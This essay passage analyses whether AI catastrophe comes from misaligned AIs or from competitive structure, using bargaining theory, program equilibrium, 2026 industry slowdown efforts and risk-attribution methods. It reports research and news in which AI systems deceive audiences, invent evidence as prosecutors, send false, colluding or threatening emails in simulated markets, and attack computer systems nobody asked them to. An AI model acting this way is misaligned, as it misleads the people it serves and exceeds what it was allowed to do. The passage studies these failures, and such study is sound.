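People who raise this objection expect loyal AIs to change the rules. Every owner in the game with a thousand companies ends up 99 worse off, so all of them would sign an enforceable agreement to keep the checks, and each AI can work out that its own owner would gain from one. Kosoy argued that once people have solved single-single alignment, they can have their existing uncooperative AIs design cooperative ones. Those AIs would also have a reason to rebuild themselves as cooperators if they saw even a small chance that others were doing the same. Kosoy wanted more research on this but found it plausible that the whole problem of cooperation reduces to aligning each AI with its own user.

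Christiano had asked why a loyal AI chief executive wouldn't warn its board. Another participant added that the AI could propose to other companies a way for everyone to slow down, and that many of them would be looking for something similar because their own AIs had reached the same conclusion. The participant asked why loyal AIs wouldn't invent the bargaining methods that Critch wanted human researchers to work on now.

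This reply is strong because it is compatible with the claim that loyal AIs can harm their owners by competing. On this view, they will notice the problem and fix it.

### A warning to the great powers

Carl Shulman made the political version of this argument. In 2021, he noted, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, and the AI and computing industries were even more concentrated than the economy as a whole. These powers already regulate companies and invade small countries for much less serious reasons than imminent human extinction. If AIs are loyal enough not to lie blatantly about an approaching extermination, he argued, superintelligent advisers will warn these governments where conflict or unregulated AI havens are likely to lead, including to the leaders' own deaths.

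Within a country, advisers would help officials spot and suppress an AI company trying to overthrow the government. Internationally, only a handful of actors would have to agree, and they could force everyone else to comply. They could also give up a lot of growth for safety and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. Shulman concluded that reasonably effective alignment would remove a "supermajority" of the risk.

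Shulman thought the great powers' motive to coordinate would resemble the one that has kept them from destroying each other with nuclear weapons, which is much stronger than their motive to deal with climate change. A leader who starts a nuclear war can expect to die in it, whereas a country that cuts its emissions pays now for a benefit that reaches the whole world over many decades. An AI adviser might warn that the country's machines will probably kill the cabinet next spring, or that each further year of automation slightly raises the chance that the cabinet's grandchildren will have no say in anything. Shulman's argument is convincing for the first kind of warning, but gradual disempowerment would mostly produce the second.

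Shulman added that the situation could change if AI allowed tiny firms and countries to match the superpowers' AI or weapons before the superpowers could stop them. Critch was also less confident about the superpowers. He saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out against its will, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power. Both estimates had fallen a good deal over the previous three years, partly because governments had started pressing the technology industry to accept regulation, the kind of response Shulman was counting on.

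### Asking for advice and taking it

Greenblatt's version of the argument needs less diplomacy. He expected people to ask AIs what would happen under various forms of government and ways of aligning AI, and to choose something else if the answer was that humans would lose all their power. He was very skeptical that people could solve alignment and then never ask. They wouldn't need an AI of their own, since any AI that wasn't trying to mislead them could tell them something useful. He allowed that problems requiring coordination might be different.

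A proponent of gradual disempowerment replied that competition would stop almost everyone from acting on the advice. Once AIs could simulate a human meeting in seconds, an organisation that waited hours or weeks for people to decide would not survive, and leaders who refused to hand over decisions would lose their positions to leaders who agreed. Greenblatt answered that he did not object to AIs making the decisions, and only expected powerful people to ask, before it was too late, whether they would still control the proceeds.

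People who get honest advice can still choose badly. The same proponent imagined a loyal AI offering to build a successor that would keep its owner competitive but had only a 90% chance of being aligned. Many owners would accept. The gamble might be reasonable for an owner who would otherwise go bankrupt, but after seven such gambles, if they are independent, the chance that all the successors are aligned is less than half (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48). A good adviser would also point this out, but the owner would still face a rival who had accepted the same offer.

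Steven Byrnes summed up the pessimistic view as a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", meaning that if people lack wisdom, an AI that exists to satisfy their preferences won't supply it. He left the argument about conflicting preferences unsettled, and this side of it matters particularly for coordination.

Someone in the discussion suggested, following Christiano's argument about strategy-stealing, that people who ignore good advice would lose influence to people who take it. If only 1% of people listened to their AIs, humans might keep a hundredth of the influence they could have had, which is bad but far from total disempowerment. The reply was that coordination doesn't work that way. If half of the decision-makers let their AIs negotiate an end to a race and the other half think the idea is stupid, the race goes on. Similarly, if half of American officials had asked their AIs early in the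 COVID pandemic how to avoid outlawing tests for the virus, and the other half had asked how to follow the letter of the law without embarrassing themselves, testing might well have stayed illegal.

How many people need to listen to their AI advisers depends on who could cause the disaster. If only a few governments and the companies under their authority could, a minority would be enough as long as it included those governments, because they could impose an agreement on everyone else. If any company with a warehouse full of chips could, nearly everyone would have to listen, or someone would have to stop those who didn't.

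The advisers may also have gaps in their understanding. One participant, explaining what he took to be Kulveit's view, considered the argument that there is no point in worrying about a problem too subtle for a loyal AI to notice, since humans wouldn't notice it either. He answered that companies build the abilities customers pay for. An AI could be superhuman at most commercial work and still be poor at research on problems that are hard to learn from training data, such as how a society slowly loses control of its institutions. It would then miss such problems even though it advised its owner sincerely.

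### Does it get easier as everyone gets smarter?

David Duvenaud doubts that personal AIs, even fully aligned ones, would necessarily solve important collective action problems in people's favour, though he isn't certain. He thinks the main question is whether these problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

He imagined neighbouring communities in an arms race, each with a highly intelligent AI as its diplomat. The diplomats might quickly agree to stop, but the more sophisticated ones might instead race to commit to demands before the others could, and so make a settlement impossible. The less sophisticated ones might refuse a complicated power-sharing deal because they feared it would eventually leave them powerless. That fear would be sensible if they couldn't fully understand a deal that another diplomat had written.

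The evidence from experiments is mixed. The AIs that emptied the lake mostly failed because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of their catches. Smarter AIs should do better at that, but they should also be better at finding loopholes. One commenter treated perfectly aligned AIs as equivalent to humans who think better and faster, and saw a race between people's ability to set up better ways of coordinating and their ability to subvert them for selfish reasons. They thought coordination would probably win if everyone improved at about the same speed. If some people improved much faster than others, differences in power would grow as well.

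Duvenaud also compared people to monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely argue on their behalf. But the important business all happens between humans in the city, where some organisations pursue only their own growth and security. The representatives can see what is happening, but they can't always create wealth as well as independent humans can, so they become a small and fairly powerless group. Companies bid enormous sums for forest land and the government taxes it heavily, so even monkeys with index funds eventually have to sell their land, and then they go broke paying rent.

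Duvenaud invited people to point out where the analogy fails. Its biggest weakness is probably the independent humans, who correspond to AIs that don't work for any person. A defender of the objection would say that a world of loyal AIs has none. If monkeys owned every company in the city and the human staff were loyal to them, some monkeys would get very rich from the rising price of land. The story works better if the independent humans stand for AIs that serve institutions, as Kulveit expects them to. It also shows that honest representation does little for someone who has nothing to bargain with.

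A researcher who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper framed the disagreement as being about how hard it is to coordinate to avoid a trap. People with loyal AIs might be fine if coordinating is easy, but if it is hard, they might walk into the trap knowingly.

### Why rational parties fail to agree

Economists and political scientists have long studied why people fail to reach agreements that would benefit them all. Their main explanations apply even when no one is foolish, so clever and loyal AI advisers aren't enough to prevent these failures.

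Private information can prevent a worthwhile deal. Suppose company A wants to pay company B to delay a risky launch. Only A knows how much the delay is worth to it, and only B knows how much the delay would cost. A has a reason to understate its figure and B to exaggerate its own, so they may fail to agree even if the delay is worth more than it costs. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that no voluntary procedure can rule out such failures without an outside subsidy, provided neither side can be sure that a worthwhile deal exists.

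If each figure is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100 million, the best possible procedure produces a deal only when the delay is worth at least $25 million more than it costs. About 44% of the worthwhile deals fall through, but these are the least valuable ones and account for only about 16% of the possible gains. The theorem also stops applying if both sides know that a deal is worth far more than it could cost, because some fixed price will then suit them whatever their private figures are. This favours Shulman, because private information is less of an obstacle when everybody knows that the alternative is death. It can still be an obstacle if the companies have different private estimates of how likely death is.

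An inability to make binding promises is a harder problem. James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explained how it can lead to war between states that understand each other perfectly. Suppose two countries are in a dispute over something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. They are equally strong today, but one has a better AI programme and would have a 90% chance of winning a war next year. If the declining country fights now, it can expect 40 (half of 100, minus the cost). If it waits, it can expect at most 20, because the rising country could then expect 80 from fighting and wouldn't accept less. The rising country would promise an even split to prevent a war today, but next year it would have no reason to keep its word. A loyal and brilliant adviser to the declining country might therefore recommend an attack.

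Even parties who trust each other may disagree about how to divide what they gain. Suppose companies A and B would gain 10 between them by slowing down together, and can divide this however they like, except that B is too small to gain more than 4. John Nash's well-known 1950 formula maximizes the product of the two gains, so A gets 6 and B gets 4. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's 1975 formula gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain, so A gets about 7.1 and B about 2.9. Both formulas have respectable arguments behind them. But if A's AI insists on the second and B's AI insists on the first, there is no deal, because their demands add up to about 11.1 and only 10 is available.

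A real agreement to slow down AI would raise the same kind of question. The leading company would want everyone to keep their current position, while the others would want time to catch up first.

Finally, an agreement can succeed and still badly harm people who took no part in it. If two countries upstream agree on how to share a river, the country downstream may get no water. Better advisers would help the upstream countries agree sooner, and would have no reason to mention the downstream country unless the upstream countries cared about it.

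### AIs that can read each other's code

Loyal AIs might be able to solve the problem of binding promises in a way that people can't. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which each player hands in a computer program, and the programs can read each other's code before they act. In the game from the previous section, two companies got 3 each for keeping their safety checks, 1 each for skipping them, and 4 and 0 if only one skipped them. Suppose each company hands in a program with the following rule:

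*Keep the checks if the other program is identical to this one. Otherwise, skip them.*

If both companies submit this program, each copy detects the match and keeps the checks. If a company submits anything else, the other company's program skips them, so the company that switched gets at most 1. Neither company can gain by changing its program, even though they meet only once and no court will enforce anything.

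This helps explain Kosoy's point about small probabilities. The conditional program gets the same result as a program that always skips the checks when its rival always skips them, but it gets 3 instead of 1 against a copy of itself. An AI therefore risks very little by adopting it, and doesn't have to be confident that others will.

The method can also sustain bad agreements. Two programs that always skip the checks, regardless of the other's code, are in equilibrium too, because neither company can do better by changing its program alone. Tennenholtz showed that programs can sustain a wide range of outcomes, as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee for itself, which in this game is 1. Company A could submit a program that keeps the checks half the time if B's program always keeps them, and otherwise always skips them. A would then average 3.5 and B only 1.5, but B would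 get no more than 1 by refusing.

If A can publish such a program first and can't change it afterwards, B's best response is to give in, so each company wants to be first. If both publish greedy programs at the same time, neither program recognises the other and both skip the checks. Duvenaud worried about this race to commit, and faster AIs would only speed it up.

A rule that requires an identical program also fails if somebody adds a comma to one copy, although later researchers have found sturdier rules. *Robust Program Equilibrium* (Caspar Oesterheld, 2019) proposes a program that occasionally cooperates unconditionally and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. This program can cooperate with others that look quite different from it. But a modern AI is much harder to read than a few lines of code, and its owner would also have to prove that the AI on display was the one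 making the decisions. Critch saw blockchain contracts, which carry out their terms automatically and in public, as an early example of technology that helps people cooperate by being transparent, though he denied that they would save the world.

### The AI race of 2026

In July 2026, many of the people building the most advanced AI asked for a way to slow down together in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that the signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. The letter says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the whole frontier (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The signatories reasoned that no company or country can slow things down alone, according to The Decoder's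 *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that they were asking for the means to coordinate later and not for a change of pace now.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, called in September for a slowdown because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. His plan has three steps, which differ in who has to agree. A company can take the first step alone by giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Anthropic committed to doing so immediately. The second, limiting the rate of progress, requires companies in democratic countries to act together, and parts of it would be legally difficult without government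 support. The third requires an understanding with authoritarian governments.

So Anthropic acted alone on the step that would let others check its behaviour, but made the step that could end its lead depend on everybody else. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a commentary on the essay, quotes the company's earlier explanation that a pause by one lab would merely "change who the front-runner is". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had responded favourably, but was wary of letting the industry regulate itself and noted that the man proposing the plan was currently winning the race.

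Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma. But that term fits only companies that would most like to race while the others hold back. Some companies might prefer that everyone hold back, and race only because they expect the others to. Suppose such a company's payoff is 3 if everyone holds back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if everyone races, and 0 if it holds back while a rival races. With one rival, it should hold back if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to do the same. With five rivals, any of whom could reduce its payoff to 0 by racing, it has to be about 87% sure that each one will hold back, if their choices are independent.

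A company like this mainly needs reassurance that the others will keep the agreement, and outside evaluators could provide a lot of it. A company in a real prisoner's dilemma would break the agreement even if it were certain the others would keep it, so only a penalty would stop it. You can't tell from public statements which kind a company is, because both kinds have good reasons to call for a joint slowdown.

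The companies reached a modest agreement in the following weeks. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for several layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators, but leaves the companies to police themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also describes the accord as voluntary. Amodei signed it and called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. On the same day, OpenAI announced a range of products meant to make its AI more persistent and independent.

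By November, Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators, and the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He instead outlined a law that would include a speed limit on AI improving itself. Anthropic was already using a 14-day version of the limit internally, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). But *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argued that by racing to stay in front, Anthropic was encouraging its competitors to race as well. Amodei had conceded that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but thought a leading company could also pull the others towards safer practices. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to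 regulate them' says JD Vance* observed that nobody seemed willing to slow down.

Actors who want restraint only if others restrain themselves seem to begin with steps that demand little of them, such as inspections, hotlines and statements of principle. These steps are still useful, since a sincere company would need inspections before it dared to do more. Such actors also turn to somebody who can bind everyone at once. There is reason to think a government could do this if it wanted to. Fortune reported that export controls had already forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own after officials examined its capabilities. But holding back a product is easier than limiting research inside a company, and no government can do either to its rivals' companies just by issuing an order.

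None of this tests what Kosoy, Shulman and Greenblatt predicted. Their advisers are loyal and highly capable, whereas one of Amodei's reasons for slowing down was that current AIs had acted against other people's computers for their own ends. In Shulman's scenario, leaders learn from an adviser they trust that they are about to die, but in 2026 humans did the public negotiating and disagreed about how serious the danger was. Shulman also said in 2021 that the more important coordination problems would probably come earlier, between humans, while AI was still being developed. The events of 2026 fit that description, and his argument about advisers applies only if people get through this period.

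One reported case offers a little evidence about whether people in charge listen to honest advice. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into outside systems. Those warnings came from human staff, who can be wrong and can't show their employer a long record of accurate forecasts. A loyal AI with such a record would be harder to ignore, but the executives would still have faced competition.

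## If a catastrophe needs both a misaligned AI and a bad structure, which is the cause?

In 2021, Rohin Shah summarised Critch's Production Web and Christiano's longer alignment failure story for his newsletter on alignment research. He found the two stories quite similar, though Critch's put more weight on humanity's failure to coordinate and Christiano's on the failure to align AIs with what people intend. Shah thought, and Critch agreed, that both failures did a lot to make the stories plausible, and that neither story would seem very plausible if either failure were removed or made much milder.

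This helps the objection less than it seems to. If Shah is right, the two stories do need misalignment, as the causal version of the objection says, but they need a coordination failure just as much. Someone could therefore argue the reverse, that Christiano's alignment failures become catastrophes only because companies and countries can't agree to slow down. Similarly, if a speeding car skids off an icy road, showing that it would have stayed on the road at a lower speed doesn't show that the ice played no part.

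How much coordination failure a story needs depends partly on its speed. A commenter on Critch's post pointed out that in the slow stories, people must keep failing to coordinate for years while they can still shut the systems down. In the fast stories, the systems go wrong suddenly, so a much shorter lapse is enough.

### Dividing up the risk

Some invented numbers make the problem clearer. Suppose the risk of catastrophe depends on two things, as follows:

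| | Companies and states fail to coordinate | Companies and states coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs are misaligned** | 20% | 5% |
| **AIs are loyal** | 1% | 0% |

If the world starts with both failures, solving alignment cuts the risk from 20% to 1%, a 95% reduction. Solving coordination instead cuts it from 20% to 5%, a 75% reduction. These reductions add up to 170%, so they can't be shares of the blame. They overlap because 14 of the 20 percentage points (20 − 5 − 1) exist only when both failures are present, so solving either one removes all 14.

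In his exchange with Christiano, Critch mentioned a measure that does add up to 100%. The Shapley value is a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint project. To apply it here, you add the two failures one at a time, in both possible orders, and average how much risk each one adds. Misalignment adds 5 points if it comes first and 19 if it comes second, while coordination failure adds 1 or 15:

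misalignment: (5 + 19)/2 = 12

coordination failure: (1 + 15)/2 = 8

Critch was dividing credit for a good outcome, not blame for a bad one. He expected that if humans survive, it will be mostly because of technical progress on bargaining, cooperation and governance rather than on alignment, and he suggested using the Shapley value to define "mostly because of". The Shapley value splits credit the same way as blame, so with these numbers he would be wrong.

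But the numbers are invented, and different ones would make him right. With only two causes, the difference between their Shapley shares always equals the difference between the risks each would pose alone (here 5 − 1 = 4). If coordination failure alone carried a risk of 9% instead of 1%, the shares would be 8 for misalignment and 12 for coordination failure. So the method can't settle the dispute between Critch and Christiano, who disagreed from the start about how dangerous competition would be if every AI were loyal.

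Shares of the blame are also a poor guide to where to spend money. Suppose both failures are currently certain, and a fixed budget could make misalignment 10% less likely or coordination failure 20% less likely. If the two are independent, spending on alignment lowers the risk by 1.9 points, and spending on coordination lowers it by 3. Coordination is the better investment, even though misalignment has the larger share of the blame. Shah guessed that technical researchers would do more good by working on alignment, but he thought that for any one person, it mattered more which topic they found more interesting. Critch strongly agreed that the choice between the two wasn't hugely important.

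### How competition produces misalignment

The table separates misalignment from bad structure, but a bad structure can cause misalignment. A company that accepts an alignment tax may lose ground to one that doesn't. Krueger pointed out that competition could therefore stop companies from using a solution to alignment that researchers had already found. Anybody who examined one of those companies' AIs would see an ordinary alignment failure, but more alignment research wouldn't have prevented it unless the research reduced the tax.

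Carl Shulman accepted a good deal of this, although he sided with Kosoy and Christiano against Critch. He called competitive pressure the main reason anyone would give poorly aligned AIs enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. He could imagine one party introducing rogue AIs that beat everyone else's because they were free of the alignment tax, or a flaw spreading from the software of one leading company or country.

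Critch thought companies deploy a system once it is reliable enough, without waiting until it is as reliable as they can make it. He expected "reliable enough" to mean good enough to protect each owner's competitive advantage, which is a much lower bar than being safe for a world economy that has to keep humans alive. Similarly, a commenter suggested that the Production Web describes a subset of misalignment failures, the ones companies are most likely to neglect because they are hard to catch or expensive to fix.

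If solving coordination also halved the chance of misalignment, because companies could then take more care, the remaining risk would be 2.5% instead of 5%. If it prevented more than four-fifths of misalignment, the remaining risk would be below 1%, and solving coordination would reduce the risk more than solving alignment would. However, Kosoy and Shulman expected loyal AIs to make coordination much easier, in which case solving alignment might also remove the 1% risk that would otherwise remain.

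Critch eventually told Christiano that the problem was "failing to cooperate on alignment", and that solving it would take skill at both cooperation and alignment. Christiano replied that he would have put it differently but broadly agreed. He saw better coordination as one of several things that would make alignment more likely, along with technical understanding and wisdom. He still thought that direct work on alignment was usually the more efficient way to achieve it.

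Structure can also lead to misuse. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone give the example of researchers who release language models because of publication requirements or concern for their reputations. Other people then use the models to produce misinformation on a large scale. Those people are misusing AI, but they have access to the models partly because of the researchers' incentives.

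### Moloch's Bargain

In an experiment at Stanford, El and Zou (2025) tried to show that competition makes AIs less honest. Their paper, *Moloch's Bargain*, names the effect after an essay by Scott Alexander, who used the god Moloch as a symbol for systems that everyone hates and nobody can stop. They had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates for Congress, and social media posts about real news articles. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

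Each model wrote two competing messages about the same product, candidate or article. Twenty simulated people, all played by another language model, commented on both messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the messages that won. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. A separate AI then checked the models' messages about new products, candidates and articles for five kinds of harmful content.

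Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The version of the training that raised sales by 6.3% raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%. The best-known result pairs that sales gain with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, which came from a different version. The rates of harmful content were low. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts nearly tripled, but only from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. In Llama's posts it fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

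El and Zou then repeated the experiment with a simulated audience described only by demographic details, such as age, education and income, instead of short biographies. The table shows the average change in harmful content for each audience.

| Type of harmful content | Audience with biographies | Audience with demographic details |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented products | +29% | +18% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | +10% | +19% |
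| Disinformation in campaigns | +25% | 0% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour | +22% | −6% |
| Disinformation on social media | +71% | +9% |

The trained models did about as well with the second audience as with the first, or better. In the election task, they won more votes with no average increase in disinformation. So the bargain in the title isn't a general law, and how much honesty a model gives up seems to depend on what its audience rewards. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. But El and Zou note that real users can use outside knowledge to penalise claims they know are false, which might reduce the problem.

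It is less clear that competition caused the dishonesty. Each message only had to beat another message from the same model, and a monopolist who trained an AI on whatever sold best might get a similar result. A later experiment had no rival. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small models to act as the prosecutor in trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. The prosecutor had to persuade an AI juror and was supposed to use only the evidence on a fixed list. The reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror's belief moved towards a conviction.

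With a sceptical juror, the prosecutors invented about one claim per case before training and more than six afterwards. They also became worse at recognising their own inventions, so some of this was confusion rather than deceit. The prosecutors faced no defence lawyer or competing prosecutor, so the immediate cause seems to have been a reward that didn't depend on whether the claims were true.

Competition still matters, because it affects which rewards companies choose. It gives them a reason to train AIs to be persuasive, and then a reason not to fix the side effects. When Wei and colleagues penalised dishonest and coercive tactics during training, the models used less than half as many of them. But these models became only about a quarter more persuasive, while the smaller of the two became three-quarters more persuasive when trained with no penalty and a simpler prompt. This lost persuasiveness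 is an alignment tax that a seller with no rivals could easily accept, but a seller with many might lose customers to one that didn't.

However, the amount of persuasiveness lost under the penalty isn't fixed. Some honest tactics, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief. When the larger model was first trained on honest examples from a stronger model, it became nearly 50% more persuasive under the penalty and still used far fewer bad tactics.

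Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied something closer to a real market. In 20 simulations, each lasting a simulated year, AIs ran rival vending machine businesses at the same location and could email each other. Their instructions were to run the business profitably, with no mention of honesty. Of the 2,583 emails they sent, 12.6% contained false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats.

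An AI was more likely to send such an email if it had recently received one from the same rival, or if it was low on stock. A model's performance didn't predict how often it sent them. This suggests that an AI's circumstances affect its honesty, but the study had no comparison group of AIs that weren't competing. Many of the false claims may have been mistakes. Li and colleagues had records of the AIs' reasoning for 218 of the bad emails and found clear evidence of bad intent in only 33.

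### Category or perspective?

Clarke and Whittlestone would probably object to asking whether a catastrophe is structural or a case of misalignment. They argue that structure is mainly a perspective on any risk, including accidents and misuse, and not a category of risks. We can therefore ask how important structural causes are for a particular risk, or how much changing people's incentives would help, but it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural. The invented example supports them, because we can know that solving coordination lowers the risk by 15 points without deciding what fraction of the original 20 was structural.

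They don't stick to this view completely, because they also say that some risks involve neither accident nor misuse, and their examples include both of Christiano's alignment failure stories. But the AIs in those stories deceive the people they work for, and Clarke and Whittlestone define accident risks as risks from AI systems that behave in unintended ways. By that definition, Christiano's stories are accidents with structural causes.

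In a later reply to criticism of the post, Clarke wrote that sorting risks now seemed mostly unnecessary and confusing. Things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often because of a complicated mixture of all three. You could name each risk after whichever cause was mostly responsible, but Clarke found it unclear what "mostly" meant. The Shapley value gives the word an exact meaning, but it requires an estimate of the risk under every combination of causes, which nobody can reliably produce for human extinction.

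Another option is to describe risks without sorting them. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, rates each risk on seven dimensions, including whether anybody intends the harm, whether it comes from one agent or several interacting, and whether it develops linearly or through feedback loops. Chin notes that people often call risks with feedback loops structural, so whether a risk is structural in this sense is separate from how many agents it involves. The Production Web would count as unintentional and multi-agent, with many feedback loops, and no one would have to decide whether it was really misalignment.

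This is useful because Chin can match different precautions to different features. For example, developers can check customers' identities when the danger is deliberate harm, and map how AIs interact when there are many of them. But it doesn't show which feature matters most. It also divides harm into intentional and unintentional, which leaves no obvious place for someone like Grace's businessman Bob, who knowingly accepts a bad outcome without wanting it.

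### The boiling flask

Critch's comparison with biology and chemistry shows that a structural account and an agent-by-agent account of the same catastrophe can both be true, but it doesn't show what the structural account adds.

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit offered a more precise answer in 1990, with what they called program explanation. Suppose a closed glass flask cracks while you boil water in it. Strictly speaking, it cracked because particular molecules hit a particular part of the glass hard enough to break it, but you would normally say it cracked because the water was boiling. That is a good explanation because at that temperature, other molecules would soon have broken the glass if those hadn't. In Jackson and Pettit's terms, the temperature "programs for" the presence of something that breaks the glass, though it doesn't break the glass itself.

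In the same way, a company pumps an aquifer dry, but competition makes it very likely that some company will. Structural causes can act through people and AIs rather than as separate forces. This is compatible with the objection's first premise, that there is an AI and a principal behind each harmful step, just as there are always molecules behind the crack. But a complete list of the companies that pumped the water would leave out the important fact that others would have pumped it if these had refused.

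The flask analogy also supports the other side. Water's temperature depends on how energetically its molecules move on average, so slowing one molecule wouldn't save the flask, but slowing them all could. People who press the objection want researchers to find an alignment method that works for every AI, not just one company's. A catastrophe that would still happen if any single AI were replaced with an aligned one might not happen if all of them were aligned.

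### Replacing one agent, or all of them

We can separate these possibilities with a substitution test. First, we replace one AI in the story with a loyal one, leave everyone else's incentives unchanged, and see whether the disaster still happens. Then we repeat the test with every AI replaced at once. Finally, we restore the original AIs and change the structure instead, for example by adding an enforceable agreement. The table gives plausible answers for three stories, including the earlier game in which a thousand companies with loyal AIs all skip their safety checks.

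| Would this prevent the disaster? | One loyal AI | Loyal AIs everywhere | An enforceable agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single AI seizes power by itself | Yes, if it replaces that AI | Yes | Perhaps not |
| The Production Web | No | Yes | Yes, if Shah is right |
| The thousand companies | No | No, they are loyal already | Yes |

The Production Web is a story about structure because replacing any one AI would make little difference, which is what Critch meant by calling the process robust and agent-agnostic. It is also a story about misalignment, because replacing all the AIs would prevent the catastrophe. Only the example of the thousand companies involves a structural failure without misalignment.

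Which replacement matters depends on who is asking. A company that wonders whether its own caution will help should consider what one loyal AI would achieve. A researcher with a method that everyone might adopt should consider what would happen if every AI were loyal. But getting everyone to adopt a method can itself be a coordination problem. Companies will adopt it without any agreement if it adds little expense or makes AIs more useful. If it makes AIs much more expensive or less useful, companies may not adopt it until somebody requires them all to.

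The test is harder to apply to real systems than to stories, partly because the answer depends on how precisely you describe the outcome. In the vending machine simulations, all 20 runs contained some misaligned emails, whichever models took part, so the presence of such emails looks structural. But their share ranged from 3.5% for one model to 38.1% for another, so the amount of dishonesty seems to have depended heavily on the choice of AI. The exact figures aren't reliable, because some models sent only a few dozen emails.

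The answer also depends on what the replacement is like. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) describes simulated markets in which AI firms undercut each other until the market collapses. When the researchers trained one firm to stabilise the market, even competitors without that training benefited. So a single well-chosen replacement can sometimes help even in what looks like a typical structural failure, where a firm that refuses to cut its prices should lose its customers. However, the competitors were all based on the same unchanging model, and rivals that kept learning might find ways to exploit the stable firm.

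The size of each company also matters. In the game with a thousand equal companies, none is large enough for its choice to affect the outcome. The real AI industry is much more concentrated, as Shulman noted. If only three companies can build the most capable systems, replacing the leadership of one might change a great deal. If its chief executive says that somebody else would have done the same thing, that is a claim about two other companies, and people can check it.
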